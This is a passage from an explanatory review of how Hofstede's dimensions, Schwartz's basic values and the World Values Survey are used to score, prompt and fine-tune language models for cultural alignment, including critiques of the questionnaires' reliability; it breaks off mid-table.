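# Using Hofstede's Dimensions, Schwartz's Values and the World Values Survey to Guide AI Behaviour, and the Limits of Doing So

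## The three frameworks and how they are applied to language models

Language models are AI systems trained to produce text, such as those used in chatbots. People in nearly every country use them, and they ask many questions that have no answer shared by all countries, such as whether to contradict a boss in a meeting, how far a grown child should defer to a parent, or how much religion should count in choosing a husband. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked whether a model's answers to such questions should differ by country, and how to tell by how much. They call the goal cultural alignment, which in this literature usually means that a model's answers closely match those of a given population.

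To measure how well a language model matches a population, researchers need data on that population. Most take it from cross-cultural research, which compares how people in different societies think and behave. They often use three frameworks: Hofstede's dimensions, Schwartz's theory of basic values and the World Values Survey (WVS).

Researchers apply these frameworks to language models partly out of concern about whose values a model reflects by default. In 2010 the psychologist Joseph Henrich and two colleagues coined the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and criticised psychology for basing its account of human nature mostly on them. When researchers gave language models survey questions written for humans, the models' answers also tended to be closest to those of WEIRD populations. If that is right, a user in Lagos or Dhaka may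 get advice based on somebody else's assumptions. A published table of national values looks like a way to detect this problem and perhaps correct it.

### Hofstede's dimensions

Geert Hofstede (1928–2020) was a Dutch social psychologist who founded the personnel research department of IBM Europe. Between 1967 and 1973, IBM surveyed staff at its subsidiaries around the world about their work and what they wanted from it, and collected some 117,000 questionnaires. Hofstede (2011), in *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, recalls that he first looked for patterns across individual employees, and found after a long struggle that the data made much more sense when he compared countries' average answers. He published the results for 40 countries in the 1980 book *Culture's Consequences*.

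The book scored countries on four dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Long-term orientation came later, from a survey of students in 23 countries that Michael Harris Bond and colleagues ran using a questionnaire developed in China. Indulgence followed in 2010, when Michael Minkov extracted it from World Values Survey data, so the frameworks are not fully independent of each other. The six definitions below follow those that *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) compiled from the original books.

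- Power distance: how far the less powerful members of a society accept and expect that power is unequal.
- Individualism, against collectivism: how far people look after only themselves and their immediate families.
- Masculinity, against femininity: how far a society prefers achievement, assertiveness and material reward to modesty and care for the weak.
- Uncertainty avoidance: how uncomfortable people feel in unclear or unpredictable situations.
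- Long-term orientation, against short-term: how far a society encourages thrift and effort for the sake of the future.
- Indulgence, against restraint: how freely people may act on their desire to enjoy life.

Scores run from about 0 to 100 and exist for between 76 and 93 countries, depending on the dimension. On power distance, Austria scores 11, the United States 40 and Guatemala 95. Hofstede holds that children acquire national values from their parents before the age of ten, as their parents did before them, so differences between countries take generations to change. If so, scores with roots in the 1970s are still usable. He also points to more than 400 significant correlations between the first five dimensions and outside data. For instance, countries with higher power distance tend to have more income inequality, and people in more individualist countries tend to walk faster. But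 individualism also correlates with national wealth, and wealth rather than values could explain many of these correlations.

Gerlach and Eriksson describe the IBM respondents as mostly highly educated, well paid, white-collar and male. Hofstede defended the sample by saying that he wanted matched samples across countries. An IBM engineer in Peru and one in Sweden have the same employer and the same kind of job, so nationality is the main remaining explanation for a difference between them. This is a fair argument for comparing the two countries, but it doesn't show that the Peruvian engineer answers as most Peruvians would.

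Researchers who want new data use the 2013 Values Survey Module (VSM 2013), which measures each dimension with four questions, 24 in all. None of them is about religion. Respondents rate, for example, how important it would be in an ideal job to have enough time for their personal life, and how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. The researcher averages the answers to each question within each country, then combines the averages into country scores using fixed weights.

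### Schwartz's values

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began with individuals. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives values from three things that people everywhere must cope with: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive. Schwartz therefore expects people in all cultures to recognise the same basic values, even if they rank them differently. His original theory has ten basic values.

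| Group | Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules |
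| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability in society, relationships and oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

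The rows follow a circle, so self-direction at the bottom is next to universalism at the top. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz gives the example of pursuing personal success. This will probably also strengthen a person's social position, which serves power, but it is likely to get in the way of helping others, which conflicts with benevolence. Similarly, seeking novelty undermines long-standing customs.

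Schwartz's circle can be used to make predictions. If a trait correlates most strongly with one value, its correlation with the others should fall progressively in both directions around the circle. Religiosity usually fits this pattern, with its highest correlation for tradition and its lowest for hedonism.

Researchers in 18 countries added values that they thought Schwartz had missed, but no eleventh basic value emerged from the analysis. The ten values did not always come out as distinct from one another, however. With the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-21), all ten were distinct in 79% of 71 samples, which were large and came from relatively developed countries. With the 40-item version, which Schwartz tried mostly on smaller groups from rich and poor countries alike, the share was 44%. He treats the values as parts of a continuum that can be divided into as many pieces as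 is useful, and a later version of the theory has 19. Merging between neighbouring values is therefore not much of a problem for his theory, though it matters more to anyone who wants ten separate scores for a model.

Each item in the PVQ-21 is a two-sentence portrait of a person rather than a mention of an abstract value. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One portrait for tradition, in paraphrase, describes someone who cares about tradition and tries to keep the customs handed down by their religion or family. Because some people rate everything high, researchers usually look at each value relative to the respondent's other answers, which gives that person's order of priorities. Schwartz deliberately leaves the situation out of the portraits because he sees basic values as goals that hold across situations, though he grants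 that people's priorities at work or at home may vary around their general ones.

### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and is repeated in many of the same countries in waves roughly five years apart. Its interviewers ask what the survey describes as representative national samples a standard set of questions about subjects including religion, work, family, politics, immigrants and happiness. According to the IHSN survey catalogue, the sampling rules for Wave 5 required at least 1,200 completed interviews in most countries and covered everyone aged 18 or over in a private household, regardless of nationality, citizenship or language. The Dutch sample therefore includes immigrants as well as farmers and pensioners, so it is not the same as a sample of Dutch culture.

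Wave 7, the newest complete wave, ran from 2017 to 2022, and a final update in April 2024 added India (surveyed in 2023) and Uzbekistan. Combined with the European Values Study's interviews from the same years, it covers more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions (European Values Study, *New dataset versions*). Wave 8 started in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand. A year later, it aimed to cover more than 80 countries, but teams in several of them, including Germany and Mexico, were still seeking funding (World Values Survey, 2025). The European Values Study began fieldwork for its own new round in December 2025, and most countries were due to follow during 2026 (European Values Study, *Survey 2026*). A researcher who compares a model with Wave 7 at the end of 2026 is therefore using answers that are between three and nine years old.

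The full questionnaire is far too long to summarise in one number, and the usual summary is a chart. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the survey, and his colleague Christian Welzel made it from ten indicators, which Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, list in full. Five of them mainly determine a country's place on the vertical axis, from traditional to secular-rational values:

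- the importance of God in the respondent's life
- whether abortion is ever justifiable
- national pride
- whether more respect for authority would be a good thing
- an autonomy index, built from the qualities that respondents want children to learn

The other five mainly determine the horizontal axis, from survival to self-expression values:

- happiness
- whether most people can be trusted
- whether homosexuality is ever justifiable
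- having signed a petition, or being willing to
- post-materialism, meaning a preference for free speech and a say in public affairs over order and stable prices

Religion counts twice, once in the question about God and again in the autonomy index, where respondents score lower if they want children to learn religious faith.

Countries keep remarkably stable positions relative to each other from wave to wave, while many drift towards the upper right of the map as they grow richer and better educated. The World Values Survey described this drift as an "emancipatory moral progression" when it announced the 2023 *WVS Cultural Map*. Survey answers can establish that the drift is happening, but not that it is moral progress. Anyone who uses the map to guide AI should be aware that its publishers consider one corner better than the others.

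### Dimensions of countries and dimensions of persons

Hofstede's scores describe countries, while Schwartz's ten values describe individual people. Averaging the values of a country's people does not necessarily give its Hofstede scores, and a small invented example shows why.

Suppose people rate from 1 to 5 how much hierarchy they accept at work and how much obedience they expect from children. In country X, one person answers 1 and 3, and another answers 3 and 1. In country Y, one answers 3 and 5, and another answers 5 and 3. Both ratings average 2 in X and 4 in Y, so a researcher comparing the countries will see them rise together and reasonably call the result a dimension of hierarchy. But within each country, the person who accepts more hierarchy at work expects less obedience from children. The dimension accurately describes the difference between X and Y but wrongly predicts how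 two people from the same country differ.

Hofstede warned against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about individuals from their group's average. He regards the dimensions for comparing societies as completely different from those for comparing individuals, and assigns the first to anthropology and the second to psychology. Similarly, Schwartz uses his basic values to describe individuals and a separate set of cultural values to compare countries, which *Schwartz Value Theory* (2015) arranges on three two-ended dimensions.

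WVS data can serve either purpose, since the file holds every respondent's answers. The map, however, plots country averages, which follow a much clearer pattern than individual answers because averaging cancels out most of what is peculiar to each person. Inglehart and Welzel report that the two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten indicators. When Greco and colleagues ran a similar analysis on individuals' answers, the two main axes accounted for 39%.

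A chatbot talks to one person at a time, and sometimes the only information it has about them is their country. That may not reveal much about their priorities among Schwartz's values. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values (2012)* draws on findings from 82 countries and reports substantial differences between individuals, whereas the average priorities of most societal groups follow a similar order.

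### Scoring, prompting and training

Researchers use the frameworks to score a model's answers, to steer those answers with a prompt, and to train the model. The frameworks differ in how they treat the importance of religion. Hofstede's questionnaire doesn't measure it. Schwartz's groups religion with family custom under tradition, so an atheist who keeps every family ritual could score about the same as a devout believer. WVS interviewers ask directly how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very).

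To score a model, a researcher asks it this question without assigning it a persona, usually many times because the answers vary. The researcher then compares the results with the human figures. Greco and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, using all ten map indicators. Its answers placed it in the secular, self-expressive quadrant, as the WEIRD hypothesis predicts.

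A much larger study complicates the hypothesis. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and translated the answers, along with those of about 95,000 Wave 7 respondents, into Schwartz's ten values. They then measured the distance between each model's set of answers and each country's. Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484 units). About half of the 21 models that the study examines most closely also gave less varied answers than any national population. These results depend on how one translates WVS questions into Schwartz's terms, which is a matter of judgement. But if they are roughly right, a model can be closer to rich Western countries than to any others and still differ greatly from them.

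Steering by prompt means telling the model whose answer to give. The simplest version is country prompting, in which the researcher tells the model to answer as a person from, for example, Egypt and checks whether its rating for God moves towards the Egyptian average. Greco and colleagues used more detailed prompts. They defined ten cultural variables, including religiosity, trust, national pride and views on raising children, and had gpt-oss-20B write a short profile of an invented person for every possible combination, 93,312 in all. A model then answered the map questions as each person. The resulting points covered a much wider region than real countries do, as one would expect of individuals.

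This is partly circular, because a persona whose profile states how religious it is will naturally give a fitting answer about God. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence that the model follows the description than that it knows anything about believers. The model also had to pick a plausible country for each persona, and it picked mostly North American and European countries, the United States most often.

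Training changes the model itself, so it gives the new answers without being instructed to. The common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One example could pair the question about God with an answer from the target population. Zhang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning only where simpler methods fail. They first test which of the ten values shift when the prompt changes or when the model reasons step by step before answering. For values that do not shift, they adjust the model's parameters, either all of them or, with a technique called LoRA, a small added set.

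Whoever prepares the training examples also has to decide which answer represents the country. If 60% of respondents choose 10 and the rest are scattered over the scale, examples that always give 10 leave out the other 40%. Examples that give the average, perhaps 8, teach the model a rating that hardly anyone chose. Sampling answers in the survey's proportions preserves the disagreement, but a user who asks once then gets the opinion of one randomly chosen respondent.

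## Giving Hofstede's questionnaire to chatbots

Researchers who want to measure a model's individualism or power distance often have it fill in the VSM 2013. The six resulting scores look just like the published country scores, but it is less clear that they are the same kind of number.

### From answers to a score

Four questions about an ideal job determine the individualism score. Respondents rate how important it would be to have time for their personal or home life (item 1), job security (item 4), interesting work (item 6) and a job that their family and friends respect (item 9). The scale runs from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, "of very little or no importance". With each country's average answers, the formula is:

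individualism = 35 × (item 4 − item 1) + 35 × (item 9 − item 6) + constant

Because low numbers mean high importance, the score rises when people care more about free time and interesting work than about security and their family's respect. Here are two invented countries:

| | Item 1 | Item 4 | Item 6 | Item 9 | Score before the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 35 × 0.4 + 35 × 1.0 = 49 |
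| Country B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 35 × (−0.4) + 35 × 0.2 = −7 |

Countries A and B score 69 and 13 with a constant of 20, and 89 and 33 with a constant of 40. The gap is 56 in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from the answers which constant is right. To put new results on the published scale, the researcher needs a reference country with a published score. If the respondents in A and B are engineers, the researcher can also survey engineers in Sweden, choose the constant that gives them Sweden's published score, and use it to calculate the scores for A and B. This works only if the samples are matched, as Hofstede's were at IBM.

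Researchers have made this mistake with human respondents too. In 2013 Hofstede described how Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa gave an earlier version of the questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They compared the results with the scores of IBM's Arab staff from around 1970 and were surprised that the two did not match. Hofstede objected that the two were not comparable, and that only a match would have been surprising. He wrote that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but not the published scores. The *Dimension data matrix*, the page of his website with those scores, lists results for Nepal and Sri Lanka separately. The editors consider these results plausible but can't confidently merge them with the rest.

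A chatbot is harder to match to IBM engineers than the students were, because it has no age, schooling or occupation. It is also unclear what would count as a group of respondents when one program gives all the answers. In *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian* (2018), Gert Jan Hofstede, who runs his father's website, asked readers to spread the message that the VSM is not a questionnaire for individuals.

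Comparing two personas of the same model avoids the problem. A researcher can prompt the model to answer as an American and then as a Chinese person, changing only the country named. Subtracting one persona's score from the other's removes the constant, and the difference can then be compared with the difference between the two countries' scores.

### Models as respondents

Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, did not have the official constants, so they compared rank orders. They told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, to answer as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country. They asked each model the questions five times and averaged the answers. For each dimension, they used Kendall's tau to compare the model's ranking of the three places with the published ranking. If there are no ties, tau is the number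 of pairs of places in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Over the dimensions available, tau averaged 0.11 for GPT-4, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and −0.73 for Llama 2. GPT-4 ranked the United States incorrectly on all six dimensions, but China on only two. Three places make only three pairs, however, and a random order would be exactly backwards one time in six. GPT-4's average is compatible with guessing, while Llama 2's is harder to attribute to chance.

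Some of the answers behind these figures are odd. When Masoud and colleagues asked about national pride, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for English chat gave no answer for China or the Arab countries and chose "not very proud" for the United States. A version fine-tuned on Chinese chose "very proud" every time. National pride is one of the four questions for long-term orientation, so a single refusal leaves that dimension without a score. The researchers also asked the questions in Arabic and Chinese without naming a country. They took the translations from Hofstede's website, whose editors warn on the *VSM 2013* page that they post translations without quality control.

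Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek’s WEIRD Behavior*, followed the VSM manual more closely. The manual requires at least 20 respondents per group, so they ran the questionnaire 20 times in each condition. It also requires at least ten countries, but they had two. They tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in English and in Chinese. They told each model to be an average person, an average American or an average person from China. They also reworded some questions to ask about "the average person" rather than "you", so the model was partly describing other people.

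To imitate the variety of a population, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 2. This does not seem to have worked for every model. DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 57.5 on uncertainty avoidance in all six combinations of language and persona, which would be very unlikely if 20 runs varied as much as the answers of 20 people.

Luther and Brown chose constants that centred the models' own scores on the 0–100 scale. They then added up the distances between a model's six scores and a country's, and counted a total of 90 or less as strong alignment. When prompted in English with no country named, GPT-5 was 76.75 from the United States and 222.75 from China, while DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 from the United States and 298.5 from China. They concluded that even the Chinese company's models lean towards the United States, and that neither prompting nor language brings GPT-5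 or the DeepSeek models close to China.

These totals depend on the constants, which in turn depend on which models were in the study and which table of country scores is used. Luther and Brown's figures fit an American individualism score of 91, Hofstede's original. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that sells training based on Hofstede's framework, replaced its individualism scores in 2023, and the United States fell to 60. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the company attributes the drop to *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov, Dutt and colleagues, 2017), which used answers from 52,974 people in 56 countries. The old and new scores correlate at 0.75, according to *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025), but East Asian countries are now much closer to the United States.

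Replacing 91 with 60 and changing nothing else raises GPT-5's distance from the United States from 76.75 to 95.75, and DeepSeek-V3's from 68.5 to 99.5. Neither distance then counts as a strong alignment. GPT-4o's distance falls from 86.5 to 56.5.

The gaps between personas are more informative. The table shows the American score minus the Chinese score, rounded, for the original country scores and for two of the models when Luther and Brown prompted them in English.

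| Dimension | Countries | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −40 | −80 | −21 |
| Individualism | 71 | 93 | 63 |
| Masculinity | −4 | 7 | −70 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 16 | −51 | −38 |
| Long-term orientation | −61 | 3 | −22 |
| Indulgence | 44 | 117 | 44 |

GPT-5 clearly distinguishes Americans from Chinese people. It gets the direction of the difference right on power distance, individualism and indulgence, but exaggerates all three differences. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers are closer to the United States than to China in every condition, yet they almost reproduce the published gaps on individualism and indulgence. Both models get the difference in uncertainty avoidance backwards. Both would probably exaggerate the individualism gap if compared with the revised scores, which put the two countries closer together. These results look more like partly accurate stereotypes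 of each country than an inability to answer as anyone but an American.

### Advice requests and debate statements

Because few people ask a chatbot to rate job security from 1 to 5, other researchers have looked for Hofstede's dimensions in text closer to ordinary use.

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, prepared 50 requests for advice for each of five dimensions, leaving out indulgence. In one, the user asks whether to take a medicine that will help to protect their family, who have weak immune systems, but makes the user constantly ill. The model must choose, and taking the medicine counts as the collectivist answer. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, with 36 countries. They either told the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from the country or translated the request into a language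 closely tied to it.

They then correlated each country's published score with the share of answers that fitted the dimension. With personas, the correlation for individualism was between 0.18 and 0.46, depending on the model. It was close to zero for long-term orientation and negative for power distance in four of the five models. Taken at face value, those four models recommended more deference for countries where Hofstede reports less of it. The only strong correlation was 0.71, for GPT-4o on individualism when the researchers wrote to it in the languages most common online.

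The instruction to be proudly and thoroughly Italian encourages caricature. When the researchers asked Llama 3 about children quarrelling over toys, it opened with "Amico mio!" and continued in a mix of English and Italian, with some "thee" and "thy". A more basic problem is that the study judges answers against country scores rather than the advice Italians would give. An Italian parent might recommend negotiating over the toys whatever Italy's score is.

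The choice of table also affects whether the models' answers count as correct. Kharchenko and colleagues found that the models gave mostly collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States. This fits Hofstede's original table, in which Japan scores 46 for individualism and the United States 91. In the revised table the two countries have similar scores, so Kharchenko and colleagues treat the difference in advice as an error and suspect inaccurate training data.

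Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). When the user named a country, writing in that country's language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. The language made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's advice. Jeripity Venkata also reports that the models treat Japanese users as more collectivist than World Values Survey answers would justify. That comparison is doubtful because it treats question 45 of the Wave 7 questionnaire as a question about divorce, when it is about respect for authority.

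Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, did not use personas. They collected 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates, each relevant to at least one dimension. Agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory, for example, counts as strongly collectivist. They used two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. These models first scored what agreement with each statement would indicate, from −2 to 2, and then stated whether they agreed. Four people checked a sample and confirmed about 95% of the models' judgements that a statement was relevant to a dimension. But the four differed from each other by as much as 1.2 points on average when scoring what agreement would indicate.

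Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the country that developed them, because the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as the two populations on all six dimensions. But this comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups of models responded differently. Since agreeing and disagreeing with a statement receive opposite scores, this selection makes the groups' results roughly mirror images, and only the direction of each difference is informative. Six matches are still some evidence, since the probability of getting them all by chance is one in 64. When the researchers used all the relevant statements, DeepSeek's power distance was about as low as the American models', and its indulgence was the highest of the four models. Only Qwen consistently fitted the Chinese scores. The study's results for DeepSeek mostly match Luther and Brown's.

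Some of the statements may also measure the dimensions poorly. Wanting the UK to stay in the EU if the alternative is a hard Brexit counts as uncertainty avoidance, and wanting to abolish the American Electoral College counts as low power distance. People could hold either opinion for many other reasons.

### Testing the questionnaire on people

Scoring a model with the VSM 2013 makes sense only if the questionnaire works on humans. Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of its six scales in an international survey about norms. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues recruited 22,863 people for that survey, which they reported in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021).

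They first checked whether the four questions in each scale belong together. If all four measure individualism, countries with a high average on one should also have high averages on the others, after the researcher has reversed the questions that point the other way. Cronbach's alpha summarises how far this is true. For *k* standardised questions whose pairs have an average correlation of *r*, it is:

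alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70, which for four questions requires an average correlation between them of about 0.37. If the questions are unrelated, alpha is zero. A negative alpha means countries that score high on one question tend to score low on the others, so adding the answers cancels out part of what each measures.

| Scale | Alpha, all respondents | Alpha, female students aged 18–28 | Correlation with the published country scores |
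|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

All of these figures are poor. A correlation of 0.23 means that a country's VSM score accounts for about 5% of the variation in the published scores. The most likely cause is the choice of questions, since Hofstede and his colleagues revised the questionnaire repeatedly after 1980. Only one of the four current questions on power distance resembles a question from the IBM survey. It asks whether one should avoid having subordinates with two bosses, and it had by far the highest correlation with the published power distance scores, at 0.54.

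About 79% of the respondents were students, and their average age was 25. Many had probably never had a full-time job, which is a weakness because so many of the questions are about work. But the samples still had some use for comparing countries. Gerlach and Eriksson also calculated the World Values Survey's autonomy index for their respondents, and across 46 countries their results correlated at 0.65 with those from the survey's national samples. The young women in the table's middle column are fairly well matched from country to country, as Hofstede recommended, but their answers were hardly more consistent.

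Gerlach and Eriksson did not test the other three scales, but they cite a study by Michael Minkov and Anneli Kaasa that failed to replicate masculinity and uncertainty avoidance across 47 countries.

### The dispute over Hofstede's scores

Hofstede had already faced this criticism. In 2001 Paul Spector, Cary Cooper and Kate Sparks reported that the 1994 version of the questionnaire had alphas that were generally poor, and sometimes negative, in 23 countries. Hofstede suggested that their samples were poorly matched, and argued that the scale had to be reliable because the validity of the country scores was well established. Spector and Cooper then controlled for the respondents' demographic characteristics and found that the alphas did not improve.

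Hofstede's principle is sound, since a measure that is mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything. But the evidence for validity came largely from scores based on the IBM questions, and he used it to defend a questionnaire with different questions. That defence depends on the new questions reproducing the old scores. Gerlach and Eriksson tested this and found that for three dimensions they mostly do not.

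In 2002, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued that the large total of IBM questionnaires hid small national samples, with fewer than 200 respondents in 15 of the 40 countries. The Arab scores, by Hofstede's own account, rest on 79 respondents in the first round and 62 in the second, from seven countries. McSweeney also argued that the average answer of some IBM employees is not the culture of a nation, and that Hofstede had assumed, rather than shown, that the company and each occupation influenced employees in the same way everywhere.

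Hofstede repeated his defence of matched samples and added that a homogeneous group doesn't need to be large. He conceded that nations were imperfect units but said they were usually the only ones available. His best argument was that other researchers, studying other people, had found similar differences.

A good deal of evidence supports him on this. In 2012 Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman pooled the replications in a meta-analysis and found that they matched the original differences between countries fairly closely, though less so over time, because either the countries or the questionnaires had changed. Gerlach and Eriksson add that journals may have been less likely to publish failed replications, which would make the match look better than it is.

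Individualism has further support. In the *Online Supplementary Materials (SOM) for “Individualism-Collectivism”*, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues compared Hofstede's original individualism scores for 37 countries with four other measures of the same or a related dimension, including one from Schwartz. Hofstede's scores correlated with the other measures at 0.70 to 0.79, while those four correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.92. His scores are therefore usable but probably the weakest of the five.

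The rest of the framework is in more doubt, even among people who worked on it. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that Minkov, once Hofstede's close collaborator, now keeps only two dimensions. He merged power distance into individualism, rebuilt long-term orientation under another name, and recommended dropping masculinity and uncertainty avoidance because he could not replicate them. Gert Jan Hofstede does not want his father's name on the revised model.

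### What a model's score can support

The replications support the published differences between countries, at least on individualism, but not scores computed from a model's answers to the VSM 2013. Gerlach and Eriksson's results suggest that even if GPT-5 answered every question exactly as the average American would, its scores could be far from the published American ones, because people's own answers do not reliably reproduce those scores. The distance between a model's scores and a country's published scores is therefore weak evidence of alignment or misalignment.

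The gap between two personas of the same model is more reliable because it needs no constant, but it still depends on scales whose questions do not belong together. Comparing answers to single questions would be better. Gerlach and Eriksson have published their data, so a researcher could compare how a model and the respondents in each of 57 countries rate job security, without any weights. The researcher would have to check that the model's rating stays the same when the format of the question changes. The comparison would also cover only 12 of the 24 questions and mostly young people in cities, and the country averages would still not show how much people within each country disagree.

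## Placing models on the Inglehart–Welzel map and prompting them with a country

The World Values Survey publishes every respondent's answers, so a researcher can score a model with the same calculation used for people, without needing a missing constant. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, the model then appears as a point alongside the countries already plotted there.

### From ten answers to a point

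The model first answers the ten questions behind the map, usually several times. The questions have different scales, with two possible answers for trust, four for national pride and ten for the importance of God. To make the answers comparable, the researcher standardises each one by subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation. A standardised answer of 1 is one standard deviation above the human average.

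The next step is to combine the standardised answers using weights. These come from a principal component analysis of the human data, which looks for the weighted sums that capture as much as possible of the variation in people's answers. A further adjustment, varimax rotation, makes each question count mainly towards one axis. Greco and colleagues then rescale the two sums to fit the published map:

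horizontal = 1.81 × first sum + 0.38

vertical = 1.61 × second sum − 0.01

The table shows how to calculate a horizontal position on the map. All the numbers are invented except those in the rescaling. Higher answers mean more self-expression. The five questions that mainly affect the vertical axis have a weight of zero to keep the example short.

| Question | Model's answer | Human average | Standard deviation | Standardised | Weight | Product |
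|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (1–4) | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Most people can be trusted (0 or 1) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Homosexuality justifiable (1–10) | 9.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Signing petitions (1–3) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Post-materialism (1–3) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 1.30, so the horizontal position is 1.81 × 1.30 + 0.38 = 2.73. Almost half of the sum comes from the question about homosexuality. If the model had answered that question with the human average of 4.0 and changed nothing else, its horizontal position would be 1.65.

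A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' positions. The usual measure of misalignment is the straight-line distance between the model's position and the country's. A model at (2.7, 1.2) and a country at (0.3, −0.6) are 2.4 apart horizontally and 1.8 vertically, so the distance is 3.0. A short distance doesn't guarantee similar answers, because differences on individual questions can cancel out. A model that is much more trusting than a country's people and much less willing to sign petitions could still have the same position as the country.

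### The studies that set the pattern

Two early studies established how researchers use WVS data on language models. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues objected to technical reports that compared models with "human" performance as if all humans were alike. Their co-author Joseph Henrich had helped to coin the term WEIRD. They gave survey questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models and compared its answers directly with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, without using the map. The model was most like people in the United States and similar countries. The more a country's people differed from Americans in their answers, the less the model resembled them, with a correlation of −0.70.

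In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the map by asking them the ten questions in English. When told only to answer as an average human being, all five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They then asked the models to answer as an average human being born and living in a particular place, and repeated this for 107 countries and territories. With GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, this country prompting moved the answers closer to the right place on the map for 71–81% of the countries and territories. For the other 19–29%, it did not help or increased the distance. Country prompting worked less well with the two older models.

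Prompting with a country is most likely to worsen the match for countries near the model's unprompted position, because the model has little distance to move and any exaggeration takes it past them. Later results fit this explanation.

### Naming a nationality or writing in the language

Tao and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, but a message in Turkish might itself carry information about the user. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tried to separate the effect of language from that of nationality. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, 39 WVS questions and all 24 questions of the VSM 2013. They used 11 languages, each paired with one country, and had native speakers correct the translations. They ran the experiments in late 2024 and April 2025, so all ten models are now well behind the best.

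The researchers had to discard the answers to prompts that contained only the question, because models switched between answering as a human and answering as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important, and other times as not at all important because an AI doesn't need any. Averaging such answers produces a moderate rating that the model never gave.

That left three prompts. For Turkey, the model was asked in Turkish to reply as a human, in Turkish to reply as a Turkish person, or in English to reply as a Turkish person. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté then correlated the models' answers to 23 of the WVS questions with each country's average answers. The table shows the results for seven of the 11 countries, averaged over the ten models. Its last column compares the answers to the English prompt with Americans' answers.

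| Country named or implied | Own language, as a human | Own language, with nationality | English, with nationality | English, with nationality, compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
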